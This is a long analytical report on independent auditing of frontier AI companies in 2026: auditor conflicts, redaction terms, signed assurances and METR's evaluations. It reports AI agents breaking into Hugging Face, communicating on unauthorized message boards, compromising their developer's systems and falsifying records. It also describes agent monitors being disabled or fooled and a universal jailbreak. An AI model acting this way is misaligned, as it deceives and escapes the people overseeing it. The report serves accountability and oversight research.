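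Commercial evaluators are growing as well. Vals AI, which tests how models perform in particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026. On 18 September, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, though it says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

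Accenture also promotes the use of Anthropic's tools in other companies under a separate business relationship with Anthropic. NPR found no mention of the possible conflict in either company's press release. The researchers' letter, published on the day of the announcement, states that evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with leading AI companies. Accenture appears to fail that test, unless its other work with Anthropic is too small to count as significant. The deal is not exclusive, and Anthropic plans to bring in other evaluators, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Other evaluators would make Accenture's judgement less decisive but would not remove the conflict.

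Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, will help find and fix faults in models during training, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will also publish what it discovers. This work may well make the models safer, but an assessor who helps to build a system has a stake in finding that it works, which accountants call a self-review threat.

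Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose all financial relationships and to use standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop for favourable ones. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees accounting firms, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

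Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, which would choose and pay the assessors. If each company contributed 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a company spending $19 billion would pay about $10 million and one spending $100 billion would pay $50 million. Assessors would rotate between companies and could report interference through a protected channel.

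A pooled fund would stop a company from rewarding or punishing a particular assessor. But the companies would still provide most of the money, and Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, should start the fund. If members could cut their contributions after a year of harsh reports, every assessor would still have a reason to be lenient. A fixed formula for contributions would help, provided companies could not leave the fund whenever they liked. The fund would also need the power to assign an assessor to a company that objects, as the Gujarat researchers could.

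### What the pledges and laws of 2026 require

Most promises AI companies made in 2026 concerned access. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators "employee-like access". CNBC noted in October that nobody had settled how to fund the evaluators or whom they would report to.

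On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord, a one-page voluntary document that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company could plausibly claim to meet that wording with an auditor it chose, paid and could dismiss.

OpenAI linked its November pilot to the Accord. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors and includes protocols on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, both of which Brundage and colleagues had asked for. AI safety researchers complained that the access fell far short of Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). thezvi agrees but considers all four good choices and notes that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily.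 OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Because these arrangements are voluntary, companies can also change them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this. The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it. However, Koivula and Tlaie note that the Act's voluntary code of practice describes situations that call for independent assessment.

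California passed two laws on outside auditors in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. Fathom, which introduced the idea of these organizations in 2025, wants governments to license them and authorize them to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed both laws. In Congress, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with a similar provision, which Fathom helped draft, according to CNBC. Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards such a system.

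Freedman argues that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. But Gujarat's auditors already had government certification, and many rubber-stamped anyway. The risk of losing a licence deters an auditor only if someone checks the auditor's work and is willing to revoke the licence. Legislators who want to go beyond licensing would need to specify who assigns the auditor, who sets the fee and who repeats a sample of the tests.

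### Does independence protect against deception?

Cutting the ties between auditor and company removes the auditor's motive to overlook problems, but even a perfectly independent auditor can be wrong because the company still controls its records, staff and models. In Gujarat, auditors in both groups arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls on the day and turn them off afterwards. An honest auditor would then have accurately recorded unusually low pollution. Duflo and colleagues expected plants in the treatment group to be more tempted to run their controls only for the visit, because their auditors were more likely to report what they measured.

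Defenders of independence can reply that an independent auditor also searches harder, and the Gujarat evidence supports them. Control plants paid so little that some auditors probably never took the readings, while the higher fee and the back-checks gave treatment auditors the means and a reason to do the work. In AI, METR complained about incomplete transcripts during the Hugging Face investigation, which led OpenAI to provide a fuller set. An evaluator who feared losing a contract might not have complained.

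Some simple arithmetic shows how far this reply goes. A hidden problem reaches the public only if the auditor finds it and then reports it:

P(reported) = P(found) × P(reported | found)

Suppose an auditor with close ties to the company finds 40 percent of hidden problems and reports half of those, or 20 percent of the total. An independent auditor that found the same share and reported everything it found would report 40 percent. If it also searched hard enough to find 60 percent, it would report 60 percent. These figures are invented, like the ones below.

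Now suppose that staff have agreed on a false account and removed the relevant records. The first auditor's chance of finding a problem might fall to 5 percent and the independent auditor's to 10 percent. Independence still raises the share of problems reported from 2.5 to 10 percent. But nine out of ten problems go unreported, and readers may trust the clean report more because they know the auditor is independent.

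Independent auditing can also change how a company behaves. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cut their pollution once they expected truthful reports, presumably because cleaning up cost them less than the likely penalties. An AI company that expects truthful reports could instead hide the problem better. Its choice depends on what each option costs and how likely it is to get caught, so independent auditors do the most good when they have evidence that the company cannot easily manipulate.

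### The case for and against embedding

Embedded evaluators might obtain such evidence by spending enough time inside the company. Anthropic expects them to watch models develop during training, follow decisions as staff make them, and speak directly to employees. Staff can rehearse for a one-hour interview, but they would find it much harder to keep up a false account for months in front of someone who sees their ordinary work. An evaluator who knows the company's routines is also more likely to notice a missing document or an unusual gap in the records.

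An early trial suggests that insider access helps evaluators find technical faults. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, each sent one researcher to work on OpenAI's premises. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, and found several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected safeguards in use, but the researchers had not verified this. The trial is weaker evidence that access helps evaluators detect deception, because there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI was trying to hide the weaknesses.

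The main drawback of embedding evaluators is familiarity. Evaluators who work alongside a team for a year will come to like some of its members, understand the pressures they face and perhaps accept their explanations too readily. Duflo and colleagues cite some psychologists and economists who argue that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results suggest that incentives can at least reduce such bias, but the auditors there visited each plant for only about three days a year. An embedded evaluator has far closer contact with the host company and may also start to see it as a future employer.

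Companies also worry that evaluators who work at several firms could carry secrets to a rival, so they may restrict what evaluators see and whom they meet. Under tight restrictions, an embedded evaluator may still become friends with staff but see little more than a visitor would.

Shorter stays limit how familiar evaluators become with company staff, but leave less time to learn how the company works. Apollo plans to keep a team of six at OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. An evaluation organization could also remain at the company but rotate its individual evaluators, so that newcomers have their predecessors' notes but not their friendships with staff. A second team that never works on site could review the conclusions, much as the engineering colleges checked the auditors in Gujarat.

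## Who controls what the auditor sees and publishes

A company can restrict even an independent auditor by choosing which systems and records the auditor examines, or by limiting what the auditor publishes. Either restriction can leave the public with a false picture even if nobody at the company lies.

### How true information can mislead

A company practicing selective disclosure might show the auditor its best-behaved model, logs from a month with few incidents, or a test version with stronger safeguards than customers get. Each item would pass a correctness check, and employees would not need to agree on a false account.

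Portfolio blindness, in which an auditor examines the flagship product and misses a riskier system elsewhere, shows how large the error can be. Suppose a company runs a public chatbot and an internal coding agent that can change files across its network. The chatbot breaks its instructions in 0.2 percent of tasks and the coding agent in 6 percent. If the coding agent handles 30 percent of all tasks, the rate for the whole company is:

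0.7 × 0.2% + 0.3 × 6% = 1.94%

These figures are invented. An auditor who tests only the chatbot will measure about 0.2 percent, roughly a tenth of the true rate of 1.94 percent. More tests on the chatbot will make that estimate more precise but no closer to the true rate. The average also understates the danger, because an agent with wide permissions can do more damage each time it fails.

Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" when an auditor treats one part of a company as if it could stand for the whole. To avoid this, they want auditors to assess the organization's safety practices together.

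The released version of a model can differ from the tested one without any plan to mislead. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that outside testers had confirmed the fix. But AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). AISI's result was accurate for the version it tested, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's statement that the problem was fixed before release.

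An auditor who sees both the public and the private account can detect when the public one gives a misleading overall impression. After reading a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and other internal data, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in Anthropic's AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Outsiders with only the public version could have checked it line by line without discovering the understatement. METR's conclusion does not show that anyone at Anthropic meant to mislead.

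### The terms of METR's four-company pilot

METR had more editorial freedom in its exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI than under some earlier arrangements, which required it to submit its evaluation reports to the company for approval. None of the four companies had the right to approve the joint report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

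Other terms favoured the companies. Each could redact or anonymize any non-public information about itself. METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits that this was a subjective call. As a result, METR did not tell readers that the companies had removed a number of details that supported its main claims. A company could also leave the pilot for any reason, without public notice, until it approved the use of its non-public information.

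METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced both these terms and some of its later decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, contested relatively few redactions, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

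Leaving out a poorly supported claim is good practice, but if an auditor demands stronger proof for unflattering claims than for flattering ones, its errors will tend to favour the company. METR stands by its conclusions but states that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. A commenter on METR's summary concluded, more harshly, that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

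### How silent exit biases the published record

Companies are more likely to leave an assessment if they expect to look bad. Suppose ten companies join one, and four of them have a serious safety problem. After seeing their private drafts, half of the companies with a problem leave, but only a tenth of the others do. On average, 2 of the 4 companies with a problem remain, along with 5.4 of the other 6. The share of published companies with a serious problem is then:

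2 ÷ (2 + 5.4) ≈ 27%

The true share is 40 percent. Readers would think the industry safer than it is even if every published finding were accurate. If they knew that two or three companies had left, they could at least allow for the missing results.

A company's right to withdraw can affect a report even if no company uses it. An assessor who has spent weeks on a company has a reason to soften a sentence if the company might otherwise leave. There is no public evidence that any company threatened this in METR's pilot, and the four that stayed accepted an unwelcome finding. Staying may have done them little harm, though, because METR reported on the industry as a whole and avoided ranking them. Readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then left.

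Some companies might have refused to take part in an exercise with no established template if they could not withdraw silently. Allowing silent withdrawal was a reasonable concession for a first attempt, but it would be much harder to justify in a routine audit that customers and governments relied on.

### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI let outsiders examine how the agents had behaved. METR sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and hired Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research as a contractor. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the evidence.

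OpenAI set the period for them to investigate, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

- which models took part;
- what instructions the agents received;
- what the agents did, and in what order;
- how they reasoned;
- whether they tried to conceal their actions;
- whether they worked together;
- whether the test they were taking had contributed to their behaviour, a question that OpenAI asked to add.

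Under the agreement, the investigators could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how far the agents had compromised OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI disclosed elsewhere that agents had used unauthorized message boards since May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July. Because OpenAI made these events public, it probably did not choose the investigation's dates to hide them. But the public has only OpenAI's account of what happened outside those dates.

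During the period, the investigators still depended on OpenAI for records because they could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could not run the unreleased model behind about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had encrypted the model and withdrawn its own researchers' access too.

### How the investigators tested whether the records were complete

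OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and then about 200 more. OpenAI had found them by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. The search was a sensible way to find relevant material quickly, but it gave the investigators no way to tell how much it had missed.

The investigators found this out by comparing the transcripts with a copy of the message board the agents had used to communicate. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could find the writer's transcript for only three of those. That is 20 percent, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points because the sample is so small. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300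 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

On 3 August, before this test, the investigators had asked for a broader set of records. OpenAI said this would take substantial extra time and chose to continue with the existing records, on the understanding that the report would describe the gap. After the test showed how large the gap was, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the message board and produced about 1,200 transcripts. The investigators drew another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them, and most of the others to a likely writer. METR concluded that the transcripts now covered a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board.

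Whenever two records describe the same events, auditors can draw items at random from one and look for each in the other. But both records in this case came from OpenAI. If someone there had removed both an agent's messages and its transcript, this test would have found no mismatch. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI did this.

The fuller set also showed that the agents had falsified some of the records. OpenAI told the investigators that the transcripts were unredacted, and they saw no evidence to the contrary. A company can therefore cooperate with an auditor and still unknowingly hand over false evidence. Auditors who rely on logs need to know which employees and which AI systems could have altered them.

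The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Other copies of that model made up about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents produced more than a thousand pages. They left a large amount of data out of one draft chart, an omission the investigators took some time to notice, and they often accepted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. METR did not notice the analysis agents lying, but it is not confident that it would have.

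METR believes people could not have done comparable work by hand in the time available. But another developer's model could have rechecked a sample, which would have reduced the reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with published weights might have run on OpenAI's own computers, which would have kept the transcripts inside the company.

### Was the investigation independent?

Critics argue that three people with six days, seven fixed questions and no access to the main model could not hold OpenAI to account. In their view, OpenAI gained the good publicity of an independent investigation while controlling its scope, its evidence and parts of its text. It could also refuse to invite the same people back. Some want AI companies to let a body with powers like those of an air accident investigator examine serious incidents, and want the law to require this if the companies will not do it voluntarily.

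The agreement did prevent the investigators from asking how the behaviour arose and whether the safeguards had failed, probably the most important questions for preventing another incident. More cooperation within the agreed scope could not make up for this. The missing model is weaker evidence of obstruction, because OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

The strongest reply is that OpenAI kept cooperating when it could have stopped. It repeated a test that showed its evidence was incomplete, then supplied better evidence. The later visits changed the report substantially. Without the investigation, outsiders would have had far less to compare with OpenAI's own report.

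The work therefore deserves more trust on its seven questions than on OpenAI's overall conduct. METR agreed to narrow questions and published the work's limits in detail, so readers can see what the evidence covers. The main risk is that people who never read the report will hear only that independent researchers investigated the incident.

### Did the terms improve later in 2026?

METR had tentatively planned to repeat its multi-company exercise in late 2026, but it does not appear to have published a second joint report by early November. On 5 November, it published an assessment of a single company, Anthropic, after about 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research and development.

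The table compares the main terms of METR's three exercises.

| | Four-company pilot | Investigation at OpenAI | R&D assessment at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of work | February–March 2026 | Six days on site, July–August 2026 | About 11 weeks, August–October 2026 |
| What the company could redact | Any non-public information about itself | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Any non-public information |
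| What METR could tell readers | METR noted redactions it judged highly relevant to its conclusions | METR described redactions in wording agreed with OpenAI, and stated whether other important information was missing | METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it significantly |

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes the clearest change, which was that METR gained an explicit right to tell readers about Anthropic's redactions. METR used its access to disagree with the company. It accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

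Anthropic offered better terms for future work on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic gave up the right to veto METR's findings but can still require narrowly defined redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The permitted categories include customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, but may not reveal what Anthropic removed.

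The November assessment did not test these terms, because it began before Anthropic agreed to them and Anthropic could still redact any non-public information. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also described the assessment as separate from the company's new programme for embedded evaluators.

METR is the only evaluator with the highest of Anthropic's three planned levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. This requirement can bias the public record even more than a silent exit, because Anthropic decides after seeing the findings. Evaluators at the middle level will receive more information and be able to publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly dispute.

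### What readers can learn from a redaction statement

In a redaction statement, the auditor, who has seen the full evidence, tells readers whether the company removed anything important from the report. Without one, readers cannot tell whether a short report reflects thin evidence or heavy editing.

The statement depends on what the auditor considers important. METR might reasonably not mention a redaction that did not change the overall conclusion about risk, although an insurer or a regulator with a different question would have wanted the missing detail. A list of every redaction by subject, with a reason for each, would let readers judge for themselves.

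It also matters whether the auditor examines the company's reasons for secrecy. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (May 2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating R&D. The report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR said it did not review whether Anthropic was right to withhold this evidence, so readers knew it was missing but had no independent view on whether it needed to be.

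The November assessment showed how much a company can remove even when the auditor openly discloses the removal. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow AI research, and quotes METR's statement that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions were missing. METR could publish its broad estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, but outsiders could not fully check how it had reached that figure or whether the trend was likely to continue.

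McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to speed up their own research, which would increase the risks that concerned METR. The concern about rivals is serious, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, which gave it many reasons to control what people learned about it.

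Readers can't tell why a passage was redacted. A second auditor or a regulator could read the full text in confidence and decide whether each redaction was necessary. The details would stay secret, but the public would no longer have to rely only on one auditor and the company it assessed.

### Letting the auditor choose, and publishing the terms

Auditors can reduce selective disclosure by choosing what they examine. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and criteria, and to change the scope as problems emerge. In practice, a company could give the auditor a list of all its models, internal tools and major training runs, and the auditor would choose which to examine, set the dates and draw its own samples. This would prevent the company from steering the auditor towards its best systems, though the auditor would still need outside evidence that the list was complete.

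Companies can reasonably object to an audit without limits, because staff need time to collect records and an auditor could wander into matters unrelated to safety. The company and the auditor could agree on the main questions in advance and let the auditor extend the scope when it finds a specific reason. At OpenAI, for example, discovering that agents had obtained administrator access to an internal system would have justified asking how far the compromise went.

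The published report should list what the auditor asked for, what it received, who selected it and what the company refused. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident comes close, describing how OpenAI selected the transcripts and why the early set was inadequate. According to CNA, METR proposed in October that all developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

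It would be simple to disclose when companies withdraw from an audit. The auditor could name the participating companies at the start, or state at the end how many joined and how many left. Publicly traded American companies already have to report when they change financial auditors and disclose certain recent disagreements with the old one. An AI company could likewise give its reasons for leaving, and the auditor could state whether it agreed with them.

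### When a refusal counts as evidence

Financial auditors have settled rules for missing evidence. Under the international standard ISA 705, an auditor who cannot obtain enough evidence must qualify the opinion if the possible effects are material but not pervasive. If they could also be pervasive, the auditor must decline to give an opinion, or in some cases withdraw. Under the similar American standard AS 3105, an auditor should ordinarily decline to give an opinion if the client imposes restrictions that significantly limit the audit.

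Under either standard, an auditor cannot conclude from a refusal alone that the accounts are false. The auditor gives an "adverse opinion" only with enough evidence that the accounts are materially wrong. For AI audits, Brundage and colleagues recommend adverse inference, which goes further by counting an unjustified refusal against the company.

How much evidence a refusal provides depends on how often honest companies refuse too. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a company is hiding a serious problem. Companies that are hiding one refuse access 80 percent of the time, but honest companies also refuse 40 percent of the time, to protect trade secrets. Bayes' rule gives:

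P(hiding | refused) = (0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 18%

The refusal has raised the probability of concealment, but the company is still probably honest. Now suppose that the auditor offers to protect the secrets. Two named auditors will read the material in a locked room at the company, take no copies and report only whether it supports the company's claim. Honest companies now refuse only 5 percent of the time, and those with something to hide refuse 70 percent of the time:

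P(hiding | refused) = (0.1 × 0.7) ÷ (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 61%

These percentages are invented, but a refusal does mean much more after the auditor has removed the honest reasons for it. Auditors should therefore offer a secure way to inspect the material before drawing an inference from a refusal. Brundage and colleagues suggest several, including giving part of the audit team on-site access and using AI to summarize material too sensitive to share directly.

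Some secrets should remain off limits even to auditors. A company may have a legal duty to protect customers' private data, and its staff need to be able to speak to their lawyers in confidence. If these restrictions leave a question unanswered, auditors can report that without treating the restrictions as signs of guilt. Model architecture is a harder case because it may help explain a safety problem, but a rival could profit from it. An independent arbitrator could decide whether the auditor needs to see it.

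The Hugging Face investigation shows why auditors should not draw an adverse inference too soon. When OpenAI declined to assemble the broader records on 3 August, a suspicious investigator might have concluded that it was hiding them. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI supplied most of them. METR described the gap, tested how large it was and asked again, which better suited what it knew at the time. If OpenAI had then refused again without a good reason, an adverse inference would have been much easier to defend.

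The inference should also apply only to the claim that the missing evidence is about. If a company refuses to release the logs of its internal coding agent, the auditor has a reason to doubt the company's claims about that agent, but much less reason to doubt the company's tests of its public chatbot. If the company gives the auditor full access but redacts the published report, only readers are missing evidence, and what they infer should depend on whether the auditor thinks the redactions were justified.

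Adverse inference could discourage voluntary audits, because a company that admits an auditor but refuses one request might look worse than a rival that never admits an auditor. Customers and regulators who count such a refusal against a company should therefore count refusing any audit at least as heavily.

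## Signed assurances and staff interviews

When a company answers a question, the auditor has to decide how much to trust the answer. Signed assurances, or representations, commit a named person to a definite statement, while interviews let the auditor ask follow-up questions. People who have agreed on a false account can sign it and repeat it in interviews, so the auditor has to make lying riskier in a signed assurance and harder in an interview.

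### How a precise question exposes an omission

Suppose a company tested a model's hacking ability four times, and the fourth result crossed the company's danger threshold. The auditor asks whether there is anything else worth knowing about the tests. The head of safety replies that the results were broadly as expected. She has left out the fourth result but has not clearly lied, and she could later say she thought that test was faulty.

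Now suppose the auditor instead asks her to sign a statement that the attached list contains every hacking test that anyone at the company ran on any version of this model between 1 March and 31 May, including tests that staff considered faulty. She can disclose the fourth test, leave it out and sign a statement she knows is false, or refuse to sign. If she refuses, the auditor knows where to look.

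An assurance is often weakest where it refers to what the signatory knows. The meaning of "We know of no other tests" depends on who "we" are, and managers could choose a signatory who never heard about a test left out of the report. The auditor can ask the signatory to name the people she consulted and the records she checked, and to correct the statement if she learns more.

Financial auditors have long collected signed assurances from managers. Under the international standard ISA 580, these written representations are necessary evidence, but they are not sufficient on their own for any matter they cover.

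### METR's assurance checklist for GPT-5

METR sent OpenAI its assurance checklist during a three-week evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025. It concluded that the model was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to mislead them strategically about its abilities, or to copy itself and survive without human help. The model's system card, a safety report that OpenAI published in August, summarizes three assumptions behind these conclusions and the company statements that supported them:

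- Training had not given the model a reason to hide relevant information. OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, and that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
- The model's ability to underperform on purpose or sabotage research had not jumped. OpenAI stated that the measured capabilities fitted the trend in training compute, and that it had no particular reason to think the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume.
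- METR's results matched what OpenAI's own researchers had seen. OpenAI stated that it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the core results, and of no techniques or internal tools that would drastically improve the model's performance.

METR needed these answers to interpret its tests. It ran an automated check of the model's written reasoning in 789 test runs, but a clean result would mean very little if training had taught the model to keep any plan to underperform out of that reasoning. METR could not watch the training, so it relied on OpenAI's account of it. A false assurance would therefore undermine the test results too.

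OpenAI's review of METR's report also removed detail that readers need to judge the assurances. Lucas Sato of METR wrote on the forum LessWrong that the redactions covered further details and the "specific language" of the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He added that the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. But a signed assurance is useful because its wording is exact, and the public received only a summary. If a statement in the summary proved false, outsiders could not check whether the original contained a qualification that made it true.

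A later evaluation, of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, shows how much the wording matters. For GPT-5, OpenAI had said it knew of no tools that would drastically improve performance. For the newer model, it said it had shared any such tools with METR. The newer statement could be true even if OpenAI knew of such tools, as long as it had shared them all. The published summary for the newer model also includes an assurance about "GPT-5's reasoning traces". This is probably a drafting error, but in a signed statement it would mean that the assurance didn't cover the newer model's reasoning. METR said it had not independently verified any of these statements and assumed they were true.

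### How METR checked Anthropic's answers

In its first review of Anthropic's work, METR questioned the company and tried to check its answers. Anthropic had written a report in 2025 arguing that there was very little risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR agreed that the risk was low, and it describes its questioning in the appendix to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

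METR sent Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions and asked it to confirm or reject each one with a brief explanation. This time METR published the full wording of the checklist, though not the answers. Several of the assumptions are hard to evade. One is that the model had not tried to distort test results "at any point during training", which also covers earlier versions. Another is that Anthropic had shared everything it knew that researchers would consider essential for estimating the upper limit of the model's dangerous abilities. A company that confirms this while withholding an essential finding has made a false statement, even if nothing else on the checklist mentions the finding. The published review does not name anyone who signed the answers.

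After reading the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic posted an open call on its internal messaging system for volunteers with relevant knowledge. It also let METR contact the volunteers and other employees privately to arrange one-to-one interviews. These were good terms because Anthropic did not choose the interviewees. But METR had completed only one interview by the time it published, so although it noticed no substantial inconsistencies, it could not compare separate accounts.

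METR had also asked Anthropic to make its answers available to staff so that they could notice errors. This conflicts with interviewing people who have not seen the answers, but an auditor can do both by holding the interviews first and then showing the answers to everyone.

A follow-up question was more useful than the interview. Anthropic had said that it put a "negligible" amount of training pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests the first answer was dishonest, but "negligible" has no fixed meaning, and a company that wanted to mislead could have defended it indefinitely. A question about how many training steps scored the model's reasoning, and on what criteria, would have been harder to answer incorrectly.

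METR also asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents it relied on. By METR's account, Anthropic answered that it had received no reports of non-compliance with its safety policy related to sabotage. That answer was narrower than the question, because an employee's complaint that the report was misleading might not fit that description. An auditor who compares each answer with the question word by word can catch such gaps and ask again.

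### Did METR's 2026 reviews go further?

METR used written answers more widely in 2026. In its four-company pilot, METR drew on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. OpenAI later updated its answers to key parts of the pilot's questionnaire for an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a company answers the same questions repeatedly, an auditor can see which answers change and ask why.

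METR gathered more evidence of its own. One of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents, and disabled or fooled it with modest effort. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR could find this small mistake only by comparing the summary with the responses.

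It is less clear whether METR checked the 2026 questionnaires by interviewing staff who had not seen the answers. OpenAI also had a legal right to block conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on non-public information. OpenAI's review did not lead METR to change its conclusions, but METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The 2026 work went further in testing particular company claims, but it did not establish a routine for catching false assurances.

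### What the law says about false statements

A signed assurance deters lying more if signing a false one has legal consequences. The main AI laws cover some false statements, but they were not written mainly for private audits.

| Law | False statements covered | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's frontier models, how it manages that risk, or whether a large developer follows its own safety framework | $1 million per violation, for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | In force since 1 January 2026 |
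| New York's RAISE Act | False statements by large developers about the safety matters the law regulates | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information supplied when the European Commission requests it | 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission's power to fine began on 2 August 2026 |
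| EU AI Act, national authorities and "notified bodies" (officially approved outside assessors) | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information supplied in reply to a request | For companies, 1 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €7.5 million, usually whichever is higher | Penalty rules in force since 2 August 2025; duties for high-risk systems start later |

SB 53 does not specify to whom a false statement must be made, so it could cover a false answer to a private auditor about catastrophic risk. Courts do not appear to have settled the point. The law exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This protects honest mistakes, but it also lets a company argue that its false answer to a vague question was reasonable.

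Under the EU Act, the Commission can fine a company for negligent as well as intentional violations, and it can object to an incomplete answer even if every sentence in it is true. But a company that lied to an evaluator it had invited voluntarily would not face those fines unless it repeated the lie to an authority. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

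### Could the fines deter a large developer?

A fine deters a company that thinks only about money if the expected fine exceeds what the company gains by lying:

probability of being caught × fine > gain from the lie

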